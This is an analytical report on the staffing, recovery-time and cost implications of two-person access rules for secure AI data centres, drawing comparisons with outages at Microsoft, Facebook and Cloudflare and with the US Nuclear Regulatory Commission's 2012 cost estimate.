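According to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*, Microsoft first said that its night team was too small to restart the cooling units in time, and it temporarily raised the team from three people to seven. It later said that the three were only the staff available to reset the units, and that they would have been enough if they had started with the units carrying the heaviest load. Rooftop cooling units would probably be outside the protected area under most two-person rules.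 If they were inside, three people could form only one pair.

### Ten rooms and a night crew of four

Suppose a power failure stops a cluster that occupies ten protected rooms. Each room needs an hour of hands-on work, such as starting network equipment, before its machines can run again. The rooms are isolated from each other, so nobody can do the work remotely or watch a colleague in another room. Four authorized technicians are on shift. For a crew of fixed size:

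**recovery time = hours per room × (rooms ÷ teams, rounded up)**

Four technicians need three rounds if they work alone and five if they work in pairs. The table also shows the effect of calling in more people, who arrive after an hour. "Room-hours lost" is the sum of the time each room is out of service.

| Arrangement | Last room back after | Room-hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lone entry, four on shift | 3 hours | 18 |
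| Two per room, four on shift | 5 hours | 30 |
| Two per room, two more people after an hour | 4 hours | 25 |
| Two per room, four more people after an hour | 3 hours | 22 |
| Lone entry, four more people after an hour | 2 hours | 16 |

Calling in four extra people would bring recovery time under the rule back to three hours. Recovery would still take an hour longer than at a site that called in the same four people and let everyone work alone.

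If the rooms hold 100,000 GPUs all working on one training job, the two extra hours that recovery takes without on-call staff waste 200,000 GPU-hours. Delaying every ordinary node repair by an hour would waste that much over three to nine years. If each room can resume work independently, as it might when answering customers' requests, the rule wastes 12 room-hours, or 120,000 GPU-hours. An operator that plans staffing only around routine repairs might therefore overlook most of the computing time the rule could waste.

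The example assumes that the second person only watches. If both can work and the job divides evenly, each pair would finish a room in half an hour and all ten rooms would be back after two and a half hours, so the rule would cause no delay. Both can work if the rule only requires two people in the room, but not if it requires one to watch the other.

The order of work matters more when there are fewer teams. In the example, nobody enters the last two rooms for four hours under the rule. Microsoft changed its procedure after the Sydney outage so that staff first restart cooling where the load is heaviest. An AI site could start with any room whose equipment the others depend on and rooms where heat or leaking coolant could damage machines.

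### Exceptions for emergencies

PE-2(3), the SL5 draft's two-person requirement, has no exception for emergencies. For dual authorization of computer commands, the draft does repeat NIST's advice to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. The same concern applies to a locked door, and a site would have to write its own exceptions before an emergency.

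Taken literally, PE-2(3) would require firefighters and medics to wait for a cleared escort. By contrast, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* requires US nuclear plants to give authorized emergency personnel prompt access. An AI site could admit rescuers immediately, send authorized staff with them if it's safe, record who went in, and inspect the room afterward for missing or added devices. At two minutes per node, inspecting a room with 1,250 nodes would take about 42 hours of labor. An emergency exception should also let a technician stay and give first aid if the other member of the pair collapses.

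Section 50.54(x) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations also lets a nuclear plant depart from its license conditions in an emergency. The plant must need to act immediately to protect public health and safety, and there must be no obvious permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection. At an operating plant, a licensed senior operator or someone more senior must approve the departure first.

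The plant security rule extends this power to security measures, including a two-person, line-of-sight rule that plants must apply in their most sensitive areas when they learn of a credible threat. A plant must document and report any suspension and reinstate the measures as soon as conditions permit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes to replace prescriptive security rules with more flexible ones, so some details may change.

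An AI site could copy most of this procedure, but the nuclear definition of an emergency wouldn't cover an outage that only costs money. It would allow lone entry to stop a leak that endangered people, for example, but not to restart an idle training job. An operator that wanted an exception for expensive outages would have to define one, perhaps by setting a minimum number of idle GPUs and a maximum wait for a second person. The SL5 draft gives some support for such an exception, because it lists keeping models available as a security objective alongside keeping them secret.

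Reviewing solo entries afterward could take more labor than the exception saves. If technicians had entered all ten rooms alone, inspecting every node would take 417 hours. If the site had to finish the inspection before reloading the weights, the exception would prolong the outage. Reviewers could do less work if door logs and video showed which racks each technician had opened.

A power failure also erases the weights from GPU memory, although drives keep their copies. In rooms where no drives store the weights, a site could let technicians restart equipment alone, then have two people check what they had touched before anyone reloaded the model. A technician working alone could still plant a device, so the check would have to include a search for one.

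Nuclear plants that lose security equipment must use substitutes that give equivalent protection. At an AI site, a cleared guard who stays in the room would satisfy PE-2(3) directly. A camera would not satisfy it and would be a weaker substitute, since a remote watcher may be unable to see inside an open server or stop a theft.

Cameras would still speed up recovery. If one of the four technicians in the example watched the video while the other three worked alone, recovery would take four hours instead of five. If a guard could watch the video instead, all four technicians could work alone and recovery would take three hours. The cameras would need power and a connection that survived the outage, and guards might already be busy at doors whose electronic locks had failed.

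The SL5 draft requires vestibules, which need power. If they check credentials over the network that has failed, technicians can't get in to repair it. The site therefore needs local copies of the access list, backup power for the locks, and a manual way in.

Manual entry can still keep some two-person control. At nuclear plants, an operator in one alarm station can't release a lock on a protected area unless an operator in the other agrees. An AI site could require two guards to agree over a wired phone line that doesn't depend on the main network. Guards couldn't use mobile phones or radios inside the rooms, because the SL5 draft bans wireless devices there.

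### How easy should an exception be?

If a shift manager can suspend the rule whenever the cluster stops, someone who wants to be alone with the model weights has a reason to cause an outage, and a corrupt technician might only need to trip a breaker to do it. If suspension needs approval from an executive who is asleep or can't be reached, the site may lose hours of computing while it keeps rooms closed that two trusted people could have reopened. The person who approves an exception should at least not be the person who enters alone.

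Facebook considered a similar trade-off worthwhile, accepting slower recovery from what it hoped would be rare outages in return for greater day-to-day security. An AI developer might agree and allow exceptions to the two-person rule only when people are in danger. The delay would then depend on how quickly the site can find more authorized people.

In the ten-room example, suppose four on-call technicians arrive after an hour and the site allows lone entry only until then. The four people on shift finish four rooms in the first hour instead of two. Four pairs then need two more hours for the remaining six rooms, so the last room is back after three hours, the same as without the exception. The exception would not help a training job that needed all ten rooms, but it would save a total of four room-hours of downtime if the rooms worked independently. A reliable call-out can therefore remove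 much of the reason for an easy exception.

### Call-outs and drills

Keeping four people on duty at all hours takes about 21 employees. If four of them were also on call each week, each employee would be on call about one week in five. To add contractors or day staff to the on-call pool, the site would have to clear them before an outage, since it couldn't vet them during one.

The call-out must also work when the company's systems are down. During Facebook's outage, employees and contractors reportedly couldn't log on to internal communication tools. An AI site could keep a printed list of phone numbers and have an outside service place the calls. The list should assign people to pairs and rooms, so that the first arrivals don't all wait at the same entrance.

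Calling everyone in at once may be a mistake if the outage is likely to last. Cloudflare's recovery took almost 41 hours. After Flexential restored clean power, Prince sent most of the team to rest until morning, which delayed the recovery but probably prevented mistakes. Under a two-person rule, one technician's exhaustion can stop both members of a pair from working, so a site needs to hold some people back for the next shift.

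Drills can show whether these plans work. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes exercises in which the company cuts power to an entire region, a group of data center buildings, without taking protective steps first. Meta began with regions not yet in service and copies of working ones. It then tested its newest and smallest working regions before cutting power to large ones that ran AI and other workloads.

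The main danger in restarting a region was a circular dependency, in which two services each need the other to start. Meta tests for these loops before it deploys new software, and has built a recovery kit that can start the essential services if the tests miss one. A site should test its door system the same way, because the system may depend on servers behind the doors it controls.

An AI site could run its first drills in halls that don't yet hold model weights. It should run later drills at night and without warning, and count only authorized people. The most useful measurement would be how long a pair takes to enter each room. A drill that starts with everyone needed already on site would miss the delay that the rule is most likely to cause.

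Drills also have to include the worst case. Facebook had practiced losing a whole region but had never simulated the loss of its backbone. Cloudflare had tested shutting down its two other Oregon data centers, but not the entire building that failed. After Cloudflare had worked for months to prepare for a similar failure, the same building lost power again on March 26, 2024. Cloudflare's *Major data center power failure (again)* (2024) reports that its main customer controls recovered that day without human intervention. In the first outage, they had been down for at least six hours.

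## Which changes in design and maintenance would reduce the number of entries?

Saving repairs for scheduled daytime visits would cut entries the most, and an operator could start now. In the 100,000-GPU example, a weekly visit to each of ten halls would replace 58 to 146 separate repair visits with about ten, but the operator would need spare machines equal to 0.6 to 1.4% of the cluster. Moving power and cooling equipment out of the protected rooms would also reduce entries. Robots, tamper-resistant GPUs and remote cameras might save more one day, but none can yet replace a second person under the SL5 draft.

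### Deferred repair

Deferred repair works as follows:

1. Software takes the failed node out of use and gives its work to a spare.
2. Staff outside the hall run diagnostic tests and order parts.
3. The node stays in its rack until the next scheduled visit.
4. A crew enters during the day and repairs every failed node in the hall.

This is a smaller change than it may seem. In the Microsoft Research paper *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (2024), Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues report that a physical repair in a cloud data center usually takes days, and that only a fraction are urgent enough to finish within hours.

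The operator needs enough spares to last from one visit to the next:

**spare nodes = expected failures between visits + 2.33 × √(expected failures between visits)**

The second term is a safety margin in case there are more failures than expected. If failures occur at random, the spares last until the next visit about 99% of the time.

| Time between visits | Expected failures | Spare nodes needed | Share of the cluster |
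|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8 to 21 | 16 to 32 | 0.1 to 0.3% |
| 7 days | 58 to 146 | 77 to 174 | 0.6 to 1.4% |
| 30 days | 250 to 625 | 287 to 684 | 2.3 to 5.5% |

The table assumes that the crew repairs the whole cluster at once. If the crew instead visits two of the ten halls each weekday, the number of broken nodes peaks on Monday morning, when the halls were last visited an average of five days earlier. About 42 to 104 nodes would be broken then, so the site could keep fewer spares, as long as a job can use spares in any hall.

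Deferral also reduces staffing, because nobody has to be on shift at night for ordinary repairs. Under a per-task rule, eight one-hour repairs a day require 58 hours of paired work a week. Two pairs on a weekday shift can do that work, and filling their four posts takes five employees, compared with 11 to keep one pair on duty around the clock. With 21 three-hour repairs a day, the total falls from 53 employees to 33. A site without the rule could also save staff by deferring repairs, so the fair comparison is the number of employees the rule adds, which falls from between 5 and 26 to between 3 and 16. These figures exclude on-call cover for leaks and other emergencies.

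Scheduled visits may also prevent some failures. Hong and colleagues describe how a technician who moves fiber cables to reach one part can disturb the connections next to it. If the visit is scheduled, software can move work off the neighboring machines before the crew arrives.

Small clusters need proportionally more spare nodes to defer repairs. A 60-node cluster with 1.2 to 3 crashes a month would need four to eight spares, or 7 to 13% of its size, to operate with only monthly visits.

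Tightly connected racks limit how long repairs can wait. Weekly visits would leave an average of 0.2 to 0.6% of nodes broken, well above the 0.1% at which Arfeen and colleagues already found a loss of usable capacity. A cluster of these racks needs at least daily visits unless its software can work around missing GPUs.

### Room size and what goes in the room

Deferral works especially well with a per-room rule, because a pair visiting a hall with several broken nodes can work on two at once. One person has to stand and watch only when the number of repairs is odd. The table assumes that all repairs take the same time and that failures are spread randomly across the halls.

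| Schedule | Hall visits per week | Labor added by the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Each repair as it comes up | 58 to 146 | 100% |
| Daily visits, ten halls | 40 to 61 | 24 to 49% |
| Daily visits, two halls | 14 | 5 to 12% |
| Weekly visits, ten halls | 10 | 3 to 9% |

Large halls save a lot of labor if crews visit daily, but little if they visit weekly. Under a per-task rule, hall size makes no difference.

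The number of rooms matters more for duties that each room requires. Going from ten rooms to two would cut hourly guard patrols from 240 entries a day to 48. On a literal reading of the SL5 draft, the same change would cut the staff needed from about 105 employees to 21.

Separate buildings also add construction costs. Thiergart and colleagues require hardened, alarmed conduit for all traffic that leaves a Red Zone from a Weight Enclave, even if the traffic is encrypted. Putting several halls inside one Red Zone would avoid the need for this conduit between them, but the two-person rule would then also apply in the corridors that connect them. The main drawback of a very large hall is that it makes a line-of-sight requirement harder to meet.

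Placing the transformers, backup batteries, pumps and chillers outside the protected area would let mechanics do many of the three to seven daily power and cooling jobs alone. Companies that issue the digital certificates behind secure websites use a similar layout. *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, a blog post from Unmitigated Risk, describes physical partitions that let such a company require several people for sensitive operations without delaying routine hardware maintenance.

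An AI site couldn't move everything, because coolant hoses and power supplies have to stay at the rack. The draft also requires an unbroken barrier wherever pipes, ducts and cables pass through a Red Zone's walls. Moving the switches to their own room would not exempt them from the rule, because that room would also have to be a Red Zone.

### Sealed operation

A more radical approach is to design a site that people rarely need to enter. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that run finished models but don't train new ones. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, uses one-way data links, and keeps the software fixed. RAND believes it could be built today with proven technology, but says the fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use. It recommends the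 design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND's summary of the design doesn't specify a repair schedule or what would happen to failed machines.

Comer, who works at RAND, and Young (2026) made similar choices in their March slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They started from the losses a data center must prevent, then removed every process step and feature it could do without. The resulting design has minimal staff on site, restricts what anyone may bring in, and serves users who can tolerate delays and intermittent service. Operators could choose when to shut down such a site for repairs.

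IBM's crash rates give a rough idea of how long a sealed site could run without repairs. If 2% of the working nodes failed each month, 89% would still work after six months and 78% after a year. At 5% a month, those figures would fall to 74% and 54%. To have its full capacity after a year, the site would need to start with 27 to 85% more nodes than it uses. With repair visits every three months, it would need 6 to 17% more. These estimates of extra nodes are probably too high, because a few bad machines tend to cause many of the crashes, but a year without repairs would still be expensive.

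Restricting what comes in also complicates repairs, because the site has to check every spare part. Installing spare nodes before the site closes would avoid some of those checks.

**Removing the weights before a visit.** A site could also erase a hall's drives and cut its power, which clears the GPU memory, before a repair crew goes in. A technician working alone would then have no weights to steal. In an ordinary cluster, this would cost more than it saves. Shutting down a hall of 1,250 nodes for eight hours loses 80,000 GPU-hours. Doing so once a month would save at most 188 hours of a second person's time. Even at a dollar per GPU-hour, each hour of labor saved would cost more than $400.

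A sealed site with intermittent service might lose little by shutting down, but it would still have to search for planted devices before reloading the model. The SL5 draft would also need new wording, because its two-person rule covers any area where protected information *may* be stored or processed, even when the machines are empty.

### Robots

Microsoft Research has built prototype robots for network repairs. According to Hong and colleagues, technicians usually repair a faulty optical link in a fixed order: they reseat the transceiver, clean it and the end of the fiber, replace the transceiver and eventually the cable, and finally replace the network card or switch. They move to the next step only if the fault returns, so one link can require several visits.

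The prototypes handle the first two steps. One has an arm that pushes cables gently apart, grips a transceiver, and unplugs or reinserts it. The other detaches the fiber, inspects and cleans both parts, and puts them back together. The whole operation takes a few minutes. Inspecting an eight-core fiber connector takes less than 30 seconds, which is faster than a well-trained person can do it. If the robot can't confirm that the parts are clean, it sends a request for human help. The paper gives no success rate, so it is hard to estimate how many visits the robots would prevent.

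Robots that fixed every link fault would handle only 9 to 20% of the repairs in the example cluster, which has about two link faults and 8 to 21 node repairs a day. Node repairs often mean replacing a GPU board, which these prototypes aren't built to do. Hong and colleagues expect data centers to use many small, specialized robots and consider humanoid robots unsuitable for most of the work.

The paper ranked automation from level 0, where people do everything, to level 4, where robots make every repair without supervision. The researchers' work in 2024 aimed for levels 2 and 3, where people still supervise or operate the robots remotely. People could stay out of the halls entirely only at level 4, and the paper considered a fully self-maintaining data center many years away.

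Later work from the same group still focused on handling transceivers. *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments* (Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses how a robot can see and plan among thin, flexible cables. The program's web page, Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure*, lists broader goals, including rack assembly, repair and decommissioning. It describes the robots as under development and names no data center that uses them routinely.

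The SL5 draft would also hinder these robots, because it bans cameras and wireless devices from Red Zones and the robots navigate by camera. A robot fixed to a rack or row could at least use a cable for power and data, but one that roams the hall would have to work without a connection or drag a cable. Someone also has to go in when a robot breaks. Hong and colleagues warn against turning today's data center technicians into robot technicians.

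Robots might take over inspection sooner than repair because inspection takes less dexterity. For SL5's weekly inspections, a camera on a rail could photograph the outside of every rack for people elsewhere to check. It couldn't see through the draft's shielded enclosures, though, or find a device hidden inside a server.

### Encryption and tamper resistance

If a technician standing at the rack couldn't extract the weights, there would be less reason to require a second person. Encrypting the drives isn't enough. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains, a processor has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, because techniques for computing on encrypted numbers can't yet handle large models at a useful speed. The strictest form of confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside the GPU, in four steps:

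1. The GPU receives the weights in encrypted form.
2. It produces a signed statement of the code it is running.
3. A key server checks the statement and releases the decryption key to that GPU alone.
4. The GPU decrypts the weights in its own memory and encrypts its results before they leave.

Someone who removed a drive or tapped the server's main memory would then get only encrypted data. An operator might apply the two-person rule only to people who open a server. Technicians could then work alone on links, power and cooling, which account for about 5 of 13 daily jobs in the example at the low failure rate and 9 of 30 at the high one. The saving would be smaller if the power and cooling equipment were already outside the area the rule covers. If the GPUs could also withstand an attack by someone who had opened the server, the rule might cover little more than the room with the key servers.

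Current GPUs fall short of this in several ways, according to Thiergart and colleagues:

- **Memory isolation.** On Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, it depends on protected hardware in the server's main processor. The draft wants the GPU to control access to its own memory, so that a compromised server can't override it.
- **Physical attack.** Vendors still exclude it from their security claims, whereas the draft requires tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including the GPU's computing cores and memory. A chip might, for example, erase its data when it detects tampering.
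- **Combined operations.** Current GPUs don't stop an attacker from stringing together permitted operations in a way that leaks the weights.

The draft also requires encryption on the links between GPUs, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave outside the scope of their paper. Newer hardware may provide this encryption. VentureBeat describes rack-scale encryption in Nvidia's Rubin NVL72, the successor to its Blackwell racks. Encrypted links would make it safer to let one person work alone on cables, but they wouldn't protect a chip from someone who opens the server.

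Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop and that chipmakers have to include them before finalizing a design. Whether suitable GPUs will arrive in time is on their list of open questions. An operator that wants to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 should therefore budget for two people in the room. Some reasons for the rule would remain even with better chips, since a technician alone with the machines could still sabotage them or plant a device.

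### Watching by camera

A person watching by video from outside could replace the second person in the room. The saving depends on how many technicians one person can watch. Suppose four technicians work in separate halls at any hour. With a second person beside each, the site needs eight posts and about 42 employees. If one remote watcher can follow all four technicians, the site needs five posts and about 26 employees. If each technician needs a dedicated watcher, the headcount stays at about 42, but the watchers no longer have to travel to the hall. A company with sites on several continents could have its day staff in one region watch the night shift in another.

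The watcher needs a trustworthy video feed, because a thief who could replay old footage would be alone in the room without anyone knowing. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne, a policy researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes combining tamper-evident cameras with access logs and signed statements from the hardware, in a form that outsiders can check. That would make a faked feed easier to detect, though the watcher still couldn't step in to stop a theft.

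The SL5 draft rules out this substitution both by requiring two people to be *present* and by banning cameras in Red Zones. The ban is part of a control on "collaborative computing devices" that also covers microphones and video conferencing, so it may be meant to prevent eavesdropping, but it makes no exception for fixed security cameras. A camera inside the room could also record screens, and its data cable would be another possible route for stealing information.

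A line-of-sight rule requires four people for two repairs at opposite ends of a hall. If a later version of the rule allowed fixed cameras, one person could watch both technicians by video, and the site would need three people, or fewer per hall if that person could cover several halls. Each hall would still have two people present, as the draft requires, and either could help if the other were hurt.

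## What did US nuclear regulators expect a two-person rule to cost?

In 2012, the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated that a two-person rule would cost 11 nuclear facilities a total of about $714,000 a year, plus a one-time $326,000 for training. The yearly sum pays for 9,750 hours of extra labor, slightly more than it takes to fill one post around the clock. The estimate was low mainly because the rule covered four kinds of task rather than all time spent in a room, and because the facilities already did much of that work in pairs. For the 100,000-GPU cluster, the same method gives only a third to a half of the hours a site would have to staff.

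The NRC, which licenses civilian nuclear facilities in the United States, never adopted the rule. Its cost estimate is still useful because it seems to be the only one a regulator has made for two-person work.

### What the rule covered

The two-person rule was one part of a wider revision of the rules on how licensees track nuclear material. It would have applied to three categories of facility:

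- **Category I** facilities hold enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium to make a weapon. Two were operating, making fuel for the US Navy and for research reactors. A third, for plutonium fuel, was under construction.
- **Category II** facilities hold material of moderate concern. None existed, but the NRC expected an application for a plant making medical isotopes.
- **Category III** facilities hold low-enriched uranium. There were three fuel plants and four enrichment plants, two of them still under construction.

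The draft notice in *COMSECY-12-0026* (Vietti-Cook, 2012) lists four tasks that would need two people: putting tamper-evident seals on containers, counting the inventory, transferring material, and handling material that isn't under active control or surveillance. The last item allowed cheaper alternatives, since one worker could handle material alone if the plant monitored it in some other way.

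The rule was stricter than the SL5 draft in one respect, because it required both people to be qualified as well as authorized, meaning each knew the procedure well enough to tell whether the other was following it. A cleared guard with no technical training could not have served as the second person. But unlike the Energy Department's definition, the rule's definition didn't require a clear view of the other person or of the material.

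The estimate left out 65 reactor sites, which were exempt because their fuel assemblies are too large and heavy for someone to remove unnoticed. The same reasoning would not exempt an AI data center, because a drive that holds a model's weights fits in a pocket.

### How the staff calculated the cost

The calculation has three inputs:

**yearly cost = facilities × extra hours per facility × cost of an hour's labor**

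The last version, the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Analysis for Proposed Rule* (2012), uses $73.20 an hour and gives these figures.

| Type of facility | Number | Extra hours per facility per year | Yearly cost for all | One-time training cost for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category I | 3 | 750 | $164,700 | $32,940 |
| Category II | 1 | 1,000 | $73,200 | $36,600 |
| Category III, fuel | 3 | 1,500 | $329,400 | $109,800 |
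| Category III, enrichment | 4 | 500 | $146,400 | $146,400 |
| Total | 11 | 9,750 hours for all | $713,700 | $325,740 |

Four of the 11 facilities were not yet operating. The other seven would have needed 7,000 extra hours a year, at a cost of $512,400.

The staff estimated the hours from its own experience, NRC working groups and agency databases. It gave one figure for each type of facility and didn't divide it among the four tasks, so readers can't tell whether the 1,500 hours at a fuel plant came from a few long inventories or many short transfers. Those hours average about four a day over a year.

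Category I facilities hold the most dangerous material, but the staff estimated that they would need only half as many extra hours as the fuel plants. The staff also estimated less time for training, 150 hours each instead of 500, because these facilities already did many operations under a similar rule. This probably also explains the lower yearly figure. The $164,700 is therefore the cost of extending two-person work at these facilities, excluding what they were already spending on it.

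### Why the total changed between versions

The NRC staff produced three versions of the analysis. The first two, both titled *Draft Regulatory Analysis for Proposed Rule*, date from June and December 2011.

| Version | Cost of an hour's labor | Two-person rule, yearly | Two-person rule, once | All changes, yearly | All changes, once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | $100 | $975,000 | $445,000 | $1,068,000 | $660,000 |
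| December 2011 | $100 | $975,000 | $445,000 | $1,055,600 | $646,000 |
| October 2012 | $73.20 | $713,700 | $325,740 | $786,095 to $800,369 | $495,198 to $518,988 |

The hours for the two-person rule are the same in all three. Its cost fell by 27% in 2012 only because the staff replaced a round $100 an hour with the average wage of a nuclear engineer, $48.80, plus 50% for benefits.

The other changes to the totals came mostly from "item control", a requirement to track individual containers and fuel elements. In December 2011, the staff cut the number of facilities that would have to set up such a system from 25 to two. In 2012, they added 63 spent-fuel storage sites and gave a range because they didn't know how many reactor sites already had an adequate system. These changes had little effect on the total because the two-person rule made up about nine-tenths of the yearly cost in every version.

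The item control estimates are a reason to be cautious about the staff's hours for the two-person rule. In 2012, the staff expected a nuclear power plant to need five hours to set up item control and three hours a year to run it. By a public meeting in March 2015, the estimate had risen to 160 hours for setup and 50 hours a year, according to Pham (2015), in *Category 3 Public Meeting to discuss the NRC's intentions*. The staff had dropped the two-person rule by then, so it never revised the hours for that rule, and they may have been just as rough.

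### The figures that Lyman reported

The most accessible account of the estimate is *The NRC and Nuclear Terrorism* (2013) by Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. It gives the cost as "a mere $165,000" for the three Category I facilities and about $550,000 for eight less sensitive ones.

Both numbers match the $164,700 and $549,000 in the 2012 analysis. Lyman doesn't say that these are yearly costs, so a reader could mistake them for the full cost of the rule. They also exclude training. With training included, ten years of the rule would cost $5.3 million at a 7% discount rate or $6.4 million at 3%, the two rates the NRC used.

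The cost is still low, averaging about $65,000 a year per facility, which is less than one full-time employee costs at the NRC's hourly rate.

### Why the estimate was so low

Most of the work on the list already took two people. According to the draft notice, all the fuel-making and enrichment plants routinely used two people to transfer material between accounting areas, and many used two-person teams for inventories, so the staff could count only the remaining tasks as extra cost. A data center where technicians normally work alone would have to pay for most of the second person's time.

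The estimate also assumes that the second person costs nothing between tasks. At 750 hours a year, a Category I facility would need a second person for about two hours a day. That is a fair measure of the cost if a qualified colleague is already in the building and can leave other work, but a plant that has to keep someone on shift in case a task comes up pays for 24 hours a day. The staff could reasonably assume that a colleague would be available, because plants can plan most of the listed tasks. Fuel plants, for example, must count their inventory at least once every 12 months and can choose a convenient week.

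The analysis leaves out the cost of recruitment, overtime, cover during leave, and work that stops because a second person is late. It includes training only once, although new employees would need it too. Wages probably didn't make the estimate too low, since few people watching a colleague apply a seal would have earned as much as a nuclear engineer.

### Was the benefit worth the price?

The staff argued mainly that the rule would help keep records accurate. A sealed container may stay closed for months or years, so a mistake made when someone seals it can go unnoticed for just as long. A second person could catch the mistake, or a deliberate false entry, and would make it harder for one employee to take material. The staff concluded that these benefits outweighed the cost but didn't try to quantify them. That would have required knowing how often people attempt thefts, how often they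 succeed with and without the rule, and how much harm a theft does.

NRC staff acknowledged, in a remark Lyman quotes, that licensees worried about the rule's effect on their operations. The NRC had invited comments on an early version, and its 2011 draft, *Amendments to Material Control and Accounting Regulations*, records that 13 letters arrived by the end of June that year. In its 2012 notice, the NRC then asked whether some operations should be exempt and whether a less burdensome approach would work.

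Lyman thought the demand for a calculation was misguided, arguing that there is no sensible way to quantify the benefit of preventing the theft of enough material for a nuclear weapon. Lyman also argued that the benefit is self-evident and the cost minimal.

This argument is strong for Category I because, although nobody can measure the benefit, even a very small reduction in the risk of theft would justify the cost. If a stolen weapon's worth of material led to $100 billion in damage, a rule costing $164,700 a year would pay for itself by preventing one such theft in about 600,000 years. The argument is weaker for the other facilities, which would have paid 77% of the yearly cost. Low-enriched uranium can't be made into a weapon without further enrichment, so a theft would do much less harm. The case for the rule there would depend more on the numbers the staff didn't have.

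### How the proposal failed

The five commissioners who head the NRC voted on the proposal twice. In the first round, then-chairman Jaczko approved publishing it for public comment with one exception (*Notation Vote Response Sheet*). Commissioners Kristine Svinicki and William Magwood voted to leave out the two-person rule, according to Lyman, but were in the minority. The commission approved publication on April 12, 2012, subject to changes (Satorius 2012, *Additional Information Responding to Staff Requirements*).

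One of the changes concerned the NRC's *backfit rule*, which generally obliges the staff to show that a new requirement on existing facilities would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost. The commission told the staff either to do this analysis or to explain more fully why an exception applied.

The staff replied that the backfit rule didn't apply. That rule had never covered requirements to collect and report information, and the staff classified the two-person rule as one of these. The 2012 notice therefore defined the rule as covering "information collection and reporting" tasks.

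In the second round, in 2013, all five commissioners voted against publication. In *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, the new chairman, Macfarlane, considered the two-person rule useful, but mainly as a protection against insiders, which made it a change to how facilities operate and therefore a backfit. Commissioner William Ostendorff argued from the staff's own estimate that a requirement with such costs was clearly more than an administrative revision.

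Ostendorff and Svinicki also doubted that lower-risk facilities should have to follow rules like those for Category I facilities without an analysis of the security benefit. Magwood wanted a careful study of the risks, and George Apostolakis asked for the backfit analysis. All five objected that the staff had estimated the rule's cost without showing its benefit, but none argued that the rule was too expensive.

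In its decision of May 10, 2013, the commission told the staff that it could remove the two-person rule and go ahead with the rest if the analysis would take too long (Bates, 2013, *Staff Requirements*). The staff did so, and the version it published for comment that November deferred the rule to an unspecified later date.

*NRC Terminates Long-Running Rulemaking on Special Nuclear Material Accounting* (Schneidmiller, 2019) reports that the commissioners unanimously ended the rest of the revision in April 2019. They objected that key parts lacked technical support and that many of the changes would bring no real benefit. Their decision was not a judgment on the two-person rule, which had been dropped six years earlier.

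The NRC had spent just over $2 million on the effort, almost three times the yearly cost of the two-person rule to all 11 facilities. Its staff had estimated that writing the regulation and its guidance would cost $259,420, though the two figures may not cover the same years.

### The same method in a GPU hall

Applied to an AI data center, the staff's method counts only the time a second technician spends in the room:

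**extra hours per year = entries per day × hours per entry × 365**

The table compares this with the posts the site would have to fill. It applies a rule of two people per task to the 8 to 21 node repairs a day expected in the 100,000-GPU cluster. It assumes one team can reach every hall, and the number of posts includes the margin for overlapping repairs.

| Repairs a day | Hours per repair | Extra hours by the NRC's method | Second-person posts needed | Hours to fill those posts |
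|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2,920 | 1 | 8,760 |
| 21 | 1 | 7,665 | 2 | 17,520 |
| 8 | 3 | 8,760 | 2 | 17,520 |
| 21 | 3 | 22,995 | 5 | 43,800 |

The NRC's method gives 33 to 52% of the hours the site would have to staff. Based on the 2,920 hours in the first row, a site would hire fewer than two people, but it would need 5.25 to keep a post filled at all hours.

The gap grows when the site is spread across several buildings. If the cluster occupies four buildings and each needs its own second person around the clock, the site has to staff 35,040 hours a year. Eight one-hour repairs a day still total 2,920 hours, so the method would count only 8% of the staffing.

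The NRC's method is least informative for a small site. A 63-node cluster would have about 15 to 38 node repairs a year. If each takes an hour, the method gives a burden of at most one week's work a year for one person. A permanent second post would take at least 230 times as many hours, so such a site would use on-call staff instead. Its main cost would be on-call pay and waiting time, which the method does not count.

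Read literally, the SL5 draft would require a site with ten halls to staff 175,200 hours a year, however few repairs it had.

The NRC's method is better for a site that already has enough authorized people on every shift, because the only staff time the rule uses there is the hours employees spend accompanying each other.

Scheduling repairs reduces the share of time the second person is idle. If a site averages eight one-hour repairs a day and holds them for weekday visits, two second-person posts on the day shift can cover them. Those posts take 4,160 staff hours a year, and the repairs fill 70% of that time, compared with a third when someone has to be available day and night.

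The weekly equipment inspection that RAND wants at SL5 is the closest match to the NRC's listed tasks. As in a nuclear inventory, people go through a room and check each item on a schedule they set themselves. A second inspector for every task would add 417 hours a week, or about 21,700 a year, almost as many as in the busiest repair case in the table. An operator could budget for these inspections by the hour, as the NRC did, but would have to budget for urgent night repairs by the post.

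## How do nuclear plants and government facilities staff and fund two-person work?

Nuclear plants and weapons sites usually set how many people must be on duty, then budget in advance for about five employees per position. The second person is an ordinary member of the crew, so budgets seldom show that person's cost separately. The closest published figure is from US nuclear power plants, where staffing a second alarm station takes about five employees and $500,000 a year. Published costs for a 2009 security rule and a 2008 fatigue rule are larger, but neither is the cost of a two-person rule.

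### Control rooms and alarm stations

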